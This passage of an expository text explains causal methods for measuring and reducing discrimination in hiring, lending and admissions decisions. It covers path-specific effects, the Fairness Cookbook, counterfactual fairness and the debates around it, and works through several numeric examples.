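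The first change moves the law from something like the sceptical view towards the benevolent one. In *Griggs*, a Duke Power vice president testified that the company expected its requirements to improve the overall quality of its workforce. This testimony did not satisfy the Supreme Court in 1971, but it might well satisfy the new standard. The office would still allow claims against practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and Duke Power's history of open segregation could count as evidence of that.

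The second change is hard to apply when a route has several steps. Segregated schooling caused the difference in diplomas, and the company's diploma requirement turned it into a difference in jobs. The disparity in jobs would not have arisen if either had been absent, so both are but-for causes. If courts treated schooling as an external factor that defeated the claim, they would exclude much of what *Griggs* covered.

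The opinion does not change Title VII or bind the courts. The National Law Review says employees can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII, and state and local agencies can enforce their own laws. By October 2026, the EEOC had also submitted for White House review a proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

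Federal agencies now use statistics on group disparities only to help prove intentional discrimination. A disparity can be evidence of a direct effect of race or sex on the decision, but it can also come entirely from another route, as Berkeley's departmental figures illustrate. Telling these routes apart matters more if agencies pursue only intentional discrimination.

### Declaring the routes in advance

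US discrimination claims usually concern practices that an employer already uses. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires a conformity assessment, technical documentation and human oversight, among other things, for high-risk AI systems. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes that institutions also publish a causal graph before they use a system, with each route marked as admissible or inadmissible. An auditor could then measure how many decisions would change if a change in A affected them only through the inadmissible routes.

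One test of the idea used 10,000 simulated credit applicants. In one version, the program approved 32.1 percent of men and 25.5 percent of women, but the measure of harm was zero because the routes through debt and credit score counted as admissible in the graph. The simulation had lowered women's credit scores by 50 points. Anyone who considered that penalty unjust would have marked the route through credit score as inadmissible and could have found harm in the same decisions.

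Kareem and Çeliktaş had two experts independently choose the arrows into the credit outcome and judge which were admissible. The experts' agreement was 0.81 on the arrows and 0.74 on admissibility, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With only two experts, the difference between these scores may not mean much. Publishing the graph in advance would make it harder for a lender to invent a justification after someone complains, but it would not stop the lender from marking every profitable route as admissible.

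## How much of a disparity comes from each causal route?

Once an institution has marked some routes from the protected attribute A to a decision as unfair, an auditor needs to know how much of the gap between groups those routes produce. For the Berkeley figures, a natural direct effect and a natural indirect effect were enough, because department choice was the only mediator. With several mediators, some indirect routes may be acceptable and others not, and part of the gap may not be an effect of A at all.

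### The effect along chosen routes

A **path-specific effect** is the effect of A along a chosen set of causal routes. To calculate it, we take the average outcome with A set to 1 along the chosen routes and 0 along all the others, then subtract the average outcome with A set to 0 everywhere. The natural direct effect is the path-specific effect along the arrow A → Y alone.

Chiappa and Isaac work through a network of linear equations with two mediators, M and L. A affects M, L and Y; M affects L and Y; and L affects Y. A background variable C also affects M, L and Y. They calculate the effect of A on Y along the direct route and every route through M, which leaves out only A → L → Y.

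Suppose this network describes pay at a firm. A is 1 for women and 0 for men, M is a manager's rating, L is job grade, C is age and Y is annual pay in thousands of dollars. With invented coefficients, the equations for an otherwise average employee are:

- M = 3 − 0.5A
- L = 1 + 0.6M − 0.4A
- Y = 20 + 2M + 10L − 3A

The firm's critics think the ratings are biased against women, but they accept the −0.4 in the second equation because fewer women apply for promotion. They therefore object to the same routes that Chiappa and Isaac chose.

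With A at 0 everywhere, the rating M is 3, the grade L is 2.8 and pay is 54. If we set A to 1 in the equations for M and Y but leave it at 0 in the equation for L, the grade responds to the lower rating but not directly to the employee being a woman. The rating falls to 2.5, the grade falls to 1 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 2.5, and pay falls to 20 + 5 + 25 − 3 = 47. The path-specific effect is therefore −7, a loss of $7,000 a year.

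In a linear network there is a shortcut, which is to multiply the coefficients along each chosen route and add up the products:

| Route | Product | Effect on pay |
|---|---|---|
| A → Y | −3 | −$3,000 |
| A → M → Y | −0.5 × 2 | −$1,000 |
| A → M → L → Y | −0.5 × 0.6 × 10 | −$3,000 |
| A → L → Y | −0.4 × 10 | −$4,000 |

The top three rows add up to the same $7,000. An auditor who measured only the direct effect would find $3,000, less than half of what the critics object to.

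The shortcut fails if the equations are not linear, for example if a poor rating costs more in a senior grade. The general calculation replaces the products with a weighted average. Writing E for an average, the outcome with A set to 1 along the chosen routes only is

Σ E[Y | A = 1, c, m, l] · P(l | A = 0, c, m) · P(m | A = 1, c) · P(c)

where the sum runs over all values of C, M and L. The probability of L uses A = 0 because A → L → Y is not one of the chosen routes.

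### Splitting an observed gap

The four routes together cost women $11,000, but the gap in the firm's payroll could be larger. Suppose the women are four years younger than the men on average, because the firm began hiring women only recently, and each year of age adds $1,000 to pay through all routes combined. Women then earn $15,000 less than men on average. Of this, $3,000 is direct, $8,000 comes through ratings and grades, and $4,000 comes from age. The $4,000 is a spurious effect, because being a woman does not affect a person's age.

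Zhang and Bareinboim published a formula in 2018 that splits an observed gap into these three parts. Plečko and Bareinboim built a general method around it, using a template they call the **standard fairness model**. The analyst sorts the columns of a data set into four groups:

- the protected attribute A
- confounders Z, which A does not influence
- mediators W, which A may influence
- the outcome Y

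In the template, A and Z can both affect W and Y, and W can affect Y. A two-headed arrow between A and Z means that some unspecified, unrecorded factor links them. For the COMPAS data, Plečko and Bareinboim treat age and sex as confounders (Z). They treat juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge as mediators (W) between race (A) and the risk rating (Y).

The template saves a good deal of work because the analyst does not have to draw the arrows inside Z or inside W. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that these arrows do not affect the three parts. An analyst who does not know whether education influences marriage or the reverse, for example, can put both in W and leave the arrow between them undrawn.

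Let Y(1) be the outcome with A set to 1, and Y(1, W(0)) the outcome with A set to 1 but the mediators as they would have been with A at 0. The gap E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] is the sum of:

- direct: E[Y(1, W(0)) | A = 0] − E[Y | A = 0]
- indirect: E[Y(1) | A = 0] − E[Y(1, W(0)) | A = 0]
- spurious: E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y(1) | A = 0]

When we add the three lines, everything cancels except the gap. At the firm, the calculation starts with the men. It first changes only how the firm treats their sex directly, then lets their ratings and grades change as well, and finally replaces them with the actual women, who are younger. (Plečko and Bareinboim measure the indirect and spurious parts in the opposite direction and subtract them, which comes to the same thing.)

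### What the split assumes

Two of the averages in these formulas are counterfactual, so the data alone do not supply them. The standard fairness model makes both identifiable.

The average E[Y(1) | A = 0] separates the spurious part from the causal parts. It equals

Σ E[Y | A = 1, z] · P(z | A = 0)

if, among people with the same recorded confounders, no hidden factor links A to the mediators or the outcome. We take the outcomes of group 1 at each value of Z and weight them by how common that value is in group 0.

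Separating the direct part from the indirect part requires E[Y(1, W(0)) | A = 0], which equals

Σ E[Y | A = 1, z, w] · P(z, w | A = 0)

This formula also assumes that no hidden factor affects both a mediator and the outcome. Kruskal's example of residence at Berkeley violates this assumption, because residence affects both department choice and admission. An analyst there could still measure the whole causal effect of sex, but could not tell how much of it was direct.

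In their lecture slides, Plečko and Bareinboim add that both groups must occur at every combination of confounder values. Estimating the direct effect requires the same for mediator values. If no woman at the firm holds the top grade, for example, we can't tell from its records what it would pay a woman in that grade, and any estimate extrapolates from lower grades.

### The Fairness Cookbook

Plečko and Bareinboim turn the split into a procedure for auditors, the **Fairness Cookbook**:

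1. Sort the data into the four groups. If there are known hidden links other than the one between A and Z, use different estimation methods.
2. Decide whether business necessity justifies differences that come from the confounders, the mediators, both or neither.
3. Estimate the direct effect and its 95 percent confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, report evidence of disparate treatment. If it includes zero, repeat the test among people with the same confounders, such as people of the same age.
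4. Unless business necessity covers the mediators, test the indirect effect in the same way. Unless it covers the confounders, test the spurious effect. If either differs from zero, report evidence of disparate impact.

These labels are looser than the legal ones, because the steps do not establish intent or single out a particular practice.

At Berkeley, the direct effect was 7.1 percentage points in favour of women when calculated from men's department choices, but 0.1 when calculated from women's. In the Cookbook, Plečko and Bareinboim average the two versions. For Berkeley's six largest departments, this gives a direct effect of +3.6 points and an indirect effect of −17.8. Averaging makes the two effects add up to the whole gap of −14.2, but the 3.6 points does not describe what would have happened to any actual group of applicants.

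Even a justified route can have too large an effect. In a revised version of their work, Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a company that replaces its old salary decisions with a program. A court forbids any direct effect of sex but allows an indirect effect through qualifications if it is the same size as under the old salaries. The same rule connects two of the conflicting statistical measures, since it leads to demographic parity if no route is justified and to predictive parity if every route is.

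### Earnings in the 2018 census

Plečko and Bareinboim applied the Cookbook to 2018 US census data on government employees. In this data, men earned on average about $14,000 a year more than women. They treated age, race and nationality as confounders, and marital and family status, education, and information about the person's work as mediators.

| Part of the gap | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
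| Direct | $9,980 | ± $1,049 |
| Indirect | $5,126 | ± $778 |
| Spurious | −$1,675 | ± $955 |

The estimates add up to $13,431, close to the observed gap. The formula printed by Plečko and Bareinboim subtracts the spurious part instead, which would give $16,781. The minus sign on the spurious estimate therefore probably means that differences in age, race and nationality slightly reduce the gap.

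More than two-thirds of the gap, $9,980, is direct, meaning that it bypasses the recorded mediators. Employers did not necessarily pay women that much less for being women, because the direct effect includes effects through mediators that were not recorded. If the firm in the pay example had no record of ratings, the $1,000 that women lose through M → Y would count as direct. Census data leave out many things that could influence pay, such as performance reviews and salary negotiations. The direct effect can also miss discrimination. If employers refuse to promote women and the data record job level, the lost pay counts as indirect.

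The indirect $5,126 combines effects through mediators that should be judged differently. An employer can often defend paying more for education, but would struggle to defend paying less because of marital status. Under the Cookbook, an analyst has to accept or reject all the mediators together. To judge them separately, the analyst needs path-specific effects, and so has to draw the arrows that the standard fairness model let them omit.

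### Are common causes a matter of fairness?

Plečko and Bareinboim's imagined analyst decides that the spurious part of the earnings gap is not discriminatory and leaves it untested. Chiappa and Isaac would not have needed to measure it, because they define unfairness in a data set as the presence of an unfair *causal* path from the sensitive attribute A and consider back-door paths "not problematic". In their example, educational background influences both how religious a person is and whether an employer hires them, so hiring rates differ by religion even though the employer looks only at education.

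Plečko and Bareinboim measure such differences and leave the judgement to whoever decides what business necessity covers. One of their reasons is redlining, in which lenders reject applicants from certain postcodes and so reject minorities more often. They treat location as a confounder to avoid claiming that race determines where people live, or the reverse. If we draw the graph this way and ignore back-door paths, redlining does not count as unfair.

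Some of this disagreement is about how to draw the graph. In Chiappa and Isaac's own graph of the COMPAS data, race affects arrests through neighbourhood, which makes neighbourhood a mediator. Housing discrimination is a good reason to draw it that way, and both approaches then count the path through neighbourhood.

Another solution, proposed by Kusner and colleagues, is to protect the causes of A as well. If a mother's race influences both her child's race and where the child grows up, they would add the mother's race to the protected attributes. Plečko and Bareinboim object that an analyst would have to record every such cause. They found that race is associated with age and sex in the COMPAS data, and that sex is associated with age and race in Adult, a widely used data set on income. Neither data set records the causes of these associations.

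The choice matters most when past discrimination may have created the link. If the firm in the pay example used to refuse to hire women, its female employees are younger because of that refusal, and few people would call the $4,000 harmless. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a similar case, a company that hires accountants by test score. Women score higher than men of the same age, but younger applicants score lower, and female applicants are younger because women tend to leave the profession earlier. The two effects are 14 percentage points each and cancel out, so the company hires men and women at the same rate. The split reveals both effects but not why women leave. The result may be acceptable if they leave by choice, but it may well not be if bad working conditions drive them out.

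Measuring the spurious part is the safer default because an auditor who excludes back-door paths in advance may never ask an employer who hires by education to defend the resulting difference between religious groups. If the auditor measures that difference, the employer can still defend it. Measuring the spurious part also fits disparate impact law better. The plaintiffs in *Griggs* had to show that the diploma requirement excluded more Black workers, not that race had caused anyone to leave school.

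### When opposite effects cancel

Each of the three parts is an average, so opposite effects can cancel, as they could between Berkeley's departments. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a start-up whose hiring depends on sex, age and whether the applicant has a PhD. Applicants without a PhD have these chances of getting the job:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 0% | 20% |
| Older | 20% | 0% |

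A PhD adds about 17 points in every case, so with or without one, being a man raises a younger applicant's chance by 20 points and lowers an older applicant's by 20 points. Half of all applicants are younger, so the natural direct effect is ½ × 20 − ½ × 20 = 0.

Averaging over women alone gives a different answer, because an unrecorded factor links sex and age, and about 59 percent of the female applicants are younger. Being men would have raised their chances by an average of 0.59 × 20 − 0.41 × 20 = 3.6 points. This average reveals the discrimination but greatly understates it, and it would also be zero if the women were evenly divided by age. Calculating the effect separately for each age group shows that being men would have raised the younger women's chances by 20 points and lowered the older women's by 20. This is why the Cookbook repeats its test among people with the same confounders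 when the overall result is not significant.

Plečko and Bareinboim call a measure more powerful than another if it can be zero only when the other is zero too. More powerful measures describe smaller subgroups, so their estimates are less certain, and an auditor who tests many subgroups will find some differences by chance. Under the standard fairness model, an auditor can identify effects for people with given values of A and Z but not, in general, for people with a particular value of a mediator, because changing A could have changed the mediator, and nobody observes both values for the same person.

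A defendant can also point to a subgroup that shows no disparity. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a company favours men by 9.2 percentage points on average, but replies that it mainly wants highly educated people and treats men and women in that group equally. The reply is accurate, but the example's equations imply that only about 8 percent of applicants are that highly educated, and the company favours men by 10 points among everyone else.

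### Counting changed decisions

Kareem and Çeliktaş, who proposed in 2026 that lenders publish their causal graphs in advance, use the **Causal Harm Rate**, the share of decisions that would change through the inadmissible routes alone. It counts changes in either direction, so opposite effects cannot cancel. For the start-up, the natural direct effect is zero but the harm rate is at least 20 percent.

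One version of the simulation included a direct penalty for women. The program approved 45.0 percent of men and 16.3 percent of women, and the harm rate was 43.0 percent. Removing the direct arrow from the graph used in the audit lowered the measured rate to 1.2 percent, although the program was the same. Adding an unnecessary arrow instead raised it only to 44.5 percent. A lender could therefore hide most of the harm by leaving one arrow out of the graph.

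Another version penalised applicants over 55, which Kareem and Çeliktaş describe as discrimination through a proxy. They report a harm rate of 38.6 percent. That rate is hard to explain, because age does not depend on sex in their equations, so changing an applicant's sex should not affect the decision through age.

They also tested the measure on German Credit, a data set of 1,000 real cases. They assumed that sex directly affects the outcome and estimated a harm rate of 20.4 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 18.9 to 22.1. The demographic parity gap was 8.7 percentage points, and they conclude that observational measures understate harm. But both figures could be correct, because the harm rate counts changed decisions in both directions, while opposite changes offset each other in the gap. If a change of sex turned 14.5 percent of applicants' decisions one way and 5.9 percent the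 other, the harm rate would be 20.4 percent and the net difference 8.6 points.

Estimating the harm rate also requires stronger assumptions than estimating an average, because the harm rate depends on what would have happened to each applicant. If the auditor can run the lender's program, flipping the attribute is enough for the direct route. But routes through income or employment also require equations that predict how each applicant's income or employment would have differed.

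## Would the decision have been the same had the person belonged to another group?

Kusner and colleagues make this comparison, for each individual, the definition of a fair prediction. Write Ŷ(a) for the prediction that a person would receive with the protected attribute A set to a. A predictor is **counterfactually fair** if, for every group a and all features x,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

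for every prediction y and every other group a′.

The terms to the right of each conditioning bar describe one applicant's actual features and group. They are the same on both sides of the equation, so the definition never compares two different people. Ŷ(a) is the prediction the applicant actually gets. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction after the three-step counterfactual calculation, in which every feature that A influences changes along with A. The formula compares probabilities because we can rarely determine all the background factors U from an applicant's file.

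Comparing probabilities can miss some unequal treatment. The bank whose two loan officers each approved only one group passes if an applicant's file records only their group, because the chance of approval is one half for either group. Yet every decision would have been reversed had the applicant belonged to the other group. Kusner and colleagues mention a stricter version, which requires Ŷ(a) and Ŷ(a′) to be equal with probability 1, but prefer the looser one. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, says the two differ only in "essentially useless scenarios". That seems right for a program being designed, but an auditor of human decisions would want the stricter version.

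The definition also ignores accuracy. As Silva points out, a lender could satisfy it by tossing a coin.

### The same person and the same file

Kusner and colleagues use the equation X = A + U to show how their definition differs from an average causal effect. The music school's first test had this form, where A is 1 for men and −1 for women, and U is aptitude. Suppose the school predicts final scores with Ŷ = X − A, which equals U.

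| | First score | Aptitude | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The same man, had he been a woman | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A woman with the same first score | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The predictor is counterfactually fair, because the man's prediction would still have been 1 had he been a woman. But an analyst who estimates the average effect of sex among students with a first score of 2 compares the first row with the third and finds a gap of 2 points. The gap arises because the students in those rows have the same score but different aptitudes. Attribute flipping also wrongly makes the predictor look unfair, since changing "man" to "woman" in the file and leaving the score at 2 moves the prediction from 1 to 3.

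An average effect over the whole population can also miss discrimination when opposite effects cancel out, as they did at the start-up that favoured younger men and older women.

### Building a predictor that passes

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only non-descendants of A, the variables that no chain of arrows from A reaches. Background factors are non-descendants because nothing in the model influences them.

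The proof follows the three steps of the counterfactual calculation. First, we update the background factors using the applicant's actual file, so the result doesn't depend on which group we set next. Second, we set A, which replaces only A's own equation. Third, we recompute the other variables, which can change only those downstream of A. None of the predictor's inputs are downstream of A, so they keep their values and the prediction stays the same.

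A predictor can also use descendants of A if the influence of A cancels out, as it does in X − A, but this influence generally won't cancel.

Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumptions, each stronger than the last:

- **Level 1** uses only recorded features that A does not influence. The analyst needs to know roughly what comes before what, but there may be few such features or none.
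- **Level 2** adds hidden traits, such as knowledge or aptitude, that influence the recorded features. The analyst has to say how, and can then estimate each person's trait from the features and A.
- **Level 3** gives an exact equation for each feature, for example a part that depends on A plus an individual remainder. The predictor uses the remainders, which anyone can calculate from the file.

Since even complete experimental data could not confirm such equations, Kusner and colleagues recommend treating any such model as provisional.

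Their learning algorithm, FairLearning, takes the causal model as given:

1. For each person in the training data, draw several plausible values of U, given that person's features and group.
2. Replace the person's row with several copies, one for each draw.
3. Train a program to predict the outcome Y from U and any recorded non-descendants of A.
4. For a new applicant, draw plausible values of U again and report the average prediction.

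The first step leaves Y out, even though the training data contain it, because a new applicant's outcome is unknown at the time of the decision.

The employment example illustrates a drawback of the averaging in the last step. In each group, 60 percent of people are qualified, but 30 percent of employers refuse to hire group 1. Suppose 90 percent of qualified people and 50 percent of unqualified people repay their loans, and the bank knows only each applicant's group and whether they have a job.

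| | Chance of being qualified | Reported prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, employed | 100% | 90% |
| Group 0, no job | 0% | 50% |
| Group 1, employed | 100% | 90% |
| Group 1, no job | 31% | 62% |

The algorithm raises its predictions for jobless members of group 1 to allow for the prejudice they may have met, and the average prediction is 74 percent in both groups. But a bank that approves everyone above 70 percent approves 60 percent of group 0 and only 42 percent of group 1, the same gap as in employment. A qualified member of group 1 whom a prejudiced employer turned away gets a prediction of 62 percent, and would have got 90 percent in group 0. A prediction based on true qualifications would satisfy the definition, but the file doesn't show who is qualified, so the bank acts on an average that doesn't satisfy it.

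### Predicting law school grades

Kusner and colleagues tried their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from college grades, entrance exam (LSAT) scores, race and sex. They believed that race and sex influence all the grades and scores, so they could not use Level 1.

For Level 2, they assumed that a hidden trait, knowledge, affects college grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades, and is unrelated to race and sex. For Level 3, they predicted college grades and LSAT scores from race and sex alone, then used the residuals (the differences between the actual and predicted values) to predict first-year grades. They trained the models on 80 percent of the students and measured the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, on the rest.

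| Inputs | RMSE |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| College grades and LSAT only | 0.894 |
| Estimated knowledge (Level 2) | 0.929 |
| Residuals (Level 3) | 0.918 |

The largest error is only about 6 percent above the smallest, but making predictors fair could reduce accuracy more on other data. Silva notes that the signal in this data set is weak relative to the noise, so no predictor had much accuracy to lose.

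To check the two ordinary predictors for fairness, Kusner and colleagues generated artificial students from the Level 2 model, changed their race or sex, and let their grades and scores change accordingly. The predictor that used all features gave different predictions when race changed but nearly the same ones when sex changed, because in the fitted model sex only weakly influenced grades and scores. The predictor without race and sex came closer to passing the check. The check assumed that the Level 2 model was true, so it could not have exposed a mistake in that model. Kusner and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that machine learning researchers usually test causal methods on simulated data that fit the method.

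A larger error may not be a loss here, since Kusner and colleagues think first-year grades are biased too. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, tested this idea on census income data with an invented protected attribute. They added recording errors to the outcomes of one group. An ordinary predictor matched the corrupted outcomes 82.8 percent of the time, and a counterfactually fair one matched them 77.0 percent of the time. The fair predictor was more accurate on the correct outcomes, by 82.0 percent to 80.3. In this simulation the invented attribute had no influence on the true outcome. If race affects how well students really do in their first year, perhaps because some have to work long hours to pay their fees, a counterfactually fair predictor predicts the true outcomes less accurately.

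### Is it just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness achieves little more than equal rates of positive predictions across groups. They reason that a counterfactually fair predictor relies on background factors unrelated to A, so its predictions are also unrelated to A and therefore satisfy demographic parity.

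For the other direction, they start from any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. They declare its output to be the hidden trait U and define a second predictor that repeats U. Changing A does not change U, so the second predictor is counterfactually fair in the causal model they have constructed. They concede that demographic parity may not be enough if someone else has already specified the causal model.

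That concession undermines most of the claim. Silva objects that calling a number a hidden trait does not make it a cause of anyone's test scores. His counterexample is a predictor that reports how many standard deviations an applicant's score lies above the average for their group. If scores follow a bell curve in each group, the predictions have the same distribution in both, so demographic parity holds.

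If an applicant from group 0 has a prediction of 2, the same person's prediction in group 1 would average 2ρ, with variance 1 − ρ². Here ρ is the correlation between the scores that people would get as members of one group and as members of the other.

| ρ | The applicant's prediction in group 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | exactly 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 on average, standard deviation 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 on average, standard deviation 1 |

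The predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1, meaning that everyone would hold the same rank in the other group. We cannot estimate ρ, even from an experiment, because we never observe the same person in both groups. The equation X = A + U assumes that ρ = 1, since it uses the same U whichever group we set.

The first direction holds more often, but it also has exceptions. The employer in Chiappa and Isaac's example hires by educational background. This satisfies counterfactual fairness because religion does not influence education, yet hiring rates differ between religions. Demographic parity can also fail if the file does not determine the background factors, as at the bank that acted on averages. Kusner and colleagues address both exceptions in an appendix. Parity follows if A and X determine the background factors, and if any recorded inputs are unrelated to A once those factors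 are known.

If predictions should satisfy parity but don't, that is evidence against the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter reran the law school study with four groups defined by race and sex. Their Level 2 predictions showed no detectable difference between the groups (p = 0.95), but their Level 3 predictions clearly differed (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). Subtracting each group's average removes differences in averages but not in the shape of the distribution, so the residuals were still related to race and sex. Silva correctly replies that the fault is in the model, not the definition, but a law school applying the method would also have to choose a model and could easily make the same mistake.

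Rosenblatt and Witter make a better case on practical grounds. They rescaled an ordinary predictor's output so that every group had the same distribution, which takes a few lines of code and no causal model. In their rerun, two versions of this method had errors of 0.919 and 0.921, against 0.936 for Level 2. Rescaling also keeps the order of people within each group, whereas the Level 2 and Level 3 predictors changed it considerably. Silva answers that predictors built on different information should be expected to rank people differently, and that the ordinary predictor's ranking was not very close to students' ranking by actual grades either. Still, a school that only wants demographic parity has little reason to build a causal model.

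Anthis and Veitch argue that the matching statistical measure depends on how the data went wrong:

| Source of the link between A and Y | Counterfactual fairness matches |
|---|---|
| A affects how the outcome is recorded, as when police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution | demographic parity |
| A and the outcome both affect who is in the data | equalized odds |
| A and the features both affect who is in the data | predictive parity |

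These matches require that A has no effect on the true outcome, that A shares no causes with the other variables, and that faithfulness holds, meaning no effects cancel exactly. Silva's predictor violates faithfulness because it subtracts the group average to cancel the influence of A. Anthis and Veitch suggest that developers could achieve counterfactual fairness by enforcing the matching measure, but a predictor tuned to pass a measure may well pass it by cancellation. The matches are therefore more useful for checking a predictor that nobody has tuned in this way.

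### People who never applied

Law school applicants are a selected group, and selection can break the link with demographic parity in a different way. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, note that most models in this literature treat the protected attribute as if it had been assigned at random. For sex, this would mean that if the men who applied to law school had been born female, they would have been just like the women who applied. But in the 1950s, many male applicants would not have gone to college had they been born female, let alone applied to law school.

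In a whole population, sex at birth can reasonably be treated as randomly assigned. Fawkes and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, all truly counterfactually fair predictors satisfy demographic parity among applicants only if sex is also as if randomly assigned among applicants. If it is not, a standard model fitted to applicants gives demographic parity but the wrong counterfactuals.

The standard kind of model cannot be right for Adult, the data set on income. Adult includes only people who met certain conditions, such as working at least some hours, and women were 0.475 times as likely as men to be included. Every woman in the census who met the conditions was included. For the model to be right, each of these women would have needed a 1/0.475, or about 210 percent, chance of inclusion had she been a man, which is impossible.

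The most troubling example is an applicant whose disability halves the time available for study. Anyone who reaches law school despite this is probably exceptional, but a model fitted to applicants treats typical applicants with and without the disability as equals.

Silva disagrees. Suppose two applicants, one disabled and one not, both score 160, and the disability raises nobody's score. The disabled applicant would then have scored at least 160 without the disability, and the other applicant would have scored at most 160 with it. A predictor that rises with both a person's score with the disability and their score without it therefore ranks the disabled applicant at least as high as the other.

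But "at least as high" allows a tie. If only exceptional disabled people apply, disabled applicants may score as well on average as other applicants. A model fitted to data on applicants would then show no effect of disability and rank the two applicants equally. Silva shows that the definition can be used to identify exceptional applicants if the model is right, but Fawkes and colleagues are correct that data on applicants alone may not be enough to build such a model.

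### Routes that many people accept

Counterfactual fairness in its basic form rules out the whole effect of A on the decision, including, at Berkeley, the part that passes through department choice. Bhadane and colleagues prove that in the usual causal graph of the Berkeley case, any counterfactually fair admissions process admits men and women at the same rate. By this standard, the campus-wide gap would be enough to show that the process was unfair, even if every committee had ignored sex.

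Kusner and colleagues anticipated this in an appendix, where they propose a **path-dependent** version. The analyst decides which causal paths are unfair and holds the variables outside those paths at their actual values. For Berkeley, the question is then whether an applicant to department d would have had the same chance of admission there had they been of the other sex. They consider this reasonable if applicants control their choice of department, so the dispute about why women chose the departments they did remains.

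Bhadane and colleagues show that if there are no hidden common causes, one can test the path-dependent version by comparing men and women within each department, much as Bickel and colleagues did in 1975. Among 5,239 doctoral students at a Dutch university between 2011 and 2021, 6.57 percent of men and 3.68 percent of women graduated with the distinction *cum laude*. Unlike Berkeley's gap, this one remained within academic fields, so the process was unfair if there were no hidden common causes. If a hidden factor could affect both the choice of field and the award, Bhadane and colleagues find that the data cannot determine whether the process was fair.

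The basic version can also be too lenient, because effects along different routes can cancel. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a firm where members of group 1 perform one unit worse on average but receive one extra unit of pay for belonging to the group. Changing someone's group would leave their pay unchanged, so the pay rule looks counterfactually fair, although it pays the groups differently for the same performance. Silva replies that Kusner and colleagues designed the criterion to build new predictions, not to judge existing pay. He adds that an analyst who accepts the route through performance can use the path-dependent version, which lets a predictor use performance but not group. This resolves the example only if the analyst has already decided which routes are fair.

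### Changing the background and not the attribute

All these versions depend on what would have happened if someone had belonged to another group. Some critics think this question has no clear meaning for traits such as race. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) avoid it by leaving the protected attribute unchanged and asking what else would have had to be different for the person to get a different decision.

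Their method uses **backtracking counterfactuals**, which von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers formalised in 2023. An ordinary counterfactual replaces the equation for A and keeps the background factors. A backtracking counterfactual keeps every equation and changes the background factors instead:

1. The analyst says which background factors a person could change, and how likely each alternative value is.
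2. The analyst supposes that the decision had been different, and works out which alternative values would explain it.
3. The unchanged equations then give the person's other features in those alternatives.

Suppose an employer makes an offer to everyone in the majority group, but only to members of the minority whose qualifications are above average. Qualifications follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, and anyone could have had any level. The average over all the levels that would earn an offer is then 0 for a majority applicant and 0.8 for a minority applicant.

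Bynum and colleagues call this range of possibilities a person's *opportunity*. One of their criteria requires every individual to have the same opportunity for each outcome as the population as a whole. They also define the *effort* needed to get a different decision as the distance between a person's present qualifications and the ones that would lead to that decision. A minority applicant at −1 has to improve by at least a full standard deviation to get an offer, while a majority applicant at −1 already has one.

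In a hiring simulation with age as the protected attribute, every predictor that avoided age and age-related circumstances satisfied the opportunity criterion when qualifications were balanced across age groups. When one qualification was unevenly distributed, no predictor satisfied it, and even random hiring would have failed. The same happened with the law school data once Bynum and colleagues counted the LSAT score itself as part of a student's opportunity, and both a random predictor and a counterfactually fair one failed.

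Bynum and colleagues conclude that fairness in such cases requires changing whatever made the qualifications unequal. That may be so, but a criterion that random hiring fails is partly a measure of inequality among the applicants, which an employer cannot remove by choosing a different rule. The analyst can make random hiring pass by deciding that the uneven qualification is not part of anyone's opportunity, which is the same kind of moral judgement as accepting a route through department choice. Backtracking still needs a causal model, and it also needs an assumption about what people could have changed about themselves.

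## How are fairer decision systems built from a causal model?

Kusner and colleagues' FairLearning algorithm bases its predictions on estimated hidden traits instead of an applicant's recorded features. Other methods keep the features and remove the unfair influence of the protected attribute A by changing the prediction formula, the values of the features, the training or the finished predictions.

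### Cancelling a proxy's influence

Kilbertus and colleagues work through a graph in which A affects a proxy P and a feature X, and P also affects X. The equations are linear, and the predictor is a weighted sum of P and X:

- P = aA + noise
- X = cA + βP + noise
- Ŷ = vP + wX

To find the proxy's total influence on the prediction, we set P to some value p and substitute:

Ŷ = vp + w(cA + βp + noise) = (v + wβ)p + w(cA + noise)

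The predictions have the same distribution for every p only if v + wβ = 0. The weight on the proxy must therefore be −β times the weight on the feature, which gives

Ŷ = w(X − βP)

The developer can still choose w to fit the data.

Suppose P is 1 for job applicants with foreign-sounding names and 0 for everyone else, and X is an interview rating out of 100. Interviewers deduct 4 points for a foreign-sounding name, so β = −4. They also rate applicants from abroad 5 points lower for reasons unrelated to their names. The predictor uses X + 4P, so an applicant with a foreign-sounding name and a rating of 60 counts as 64, the rating they would have received without such a name. The 5-point difference remains because this method is based on the benevolent view, which allows any influence that doesn't pass through the proxy.

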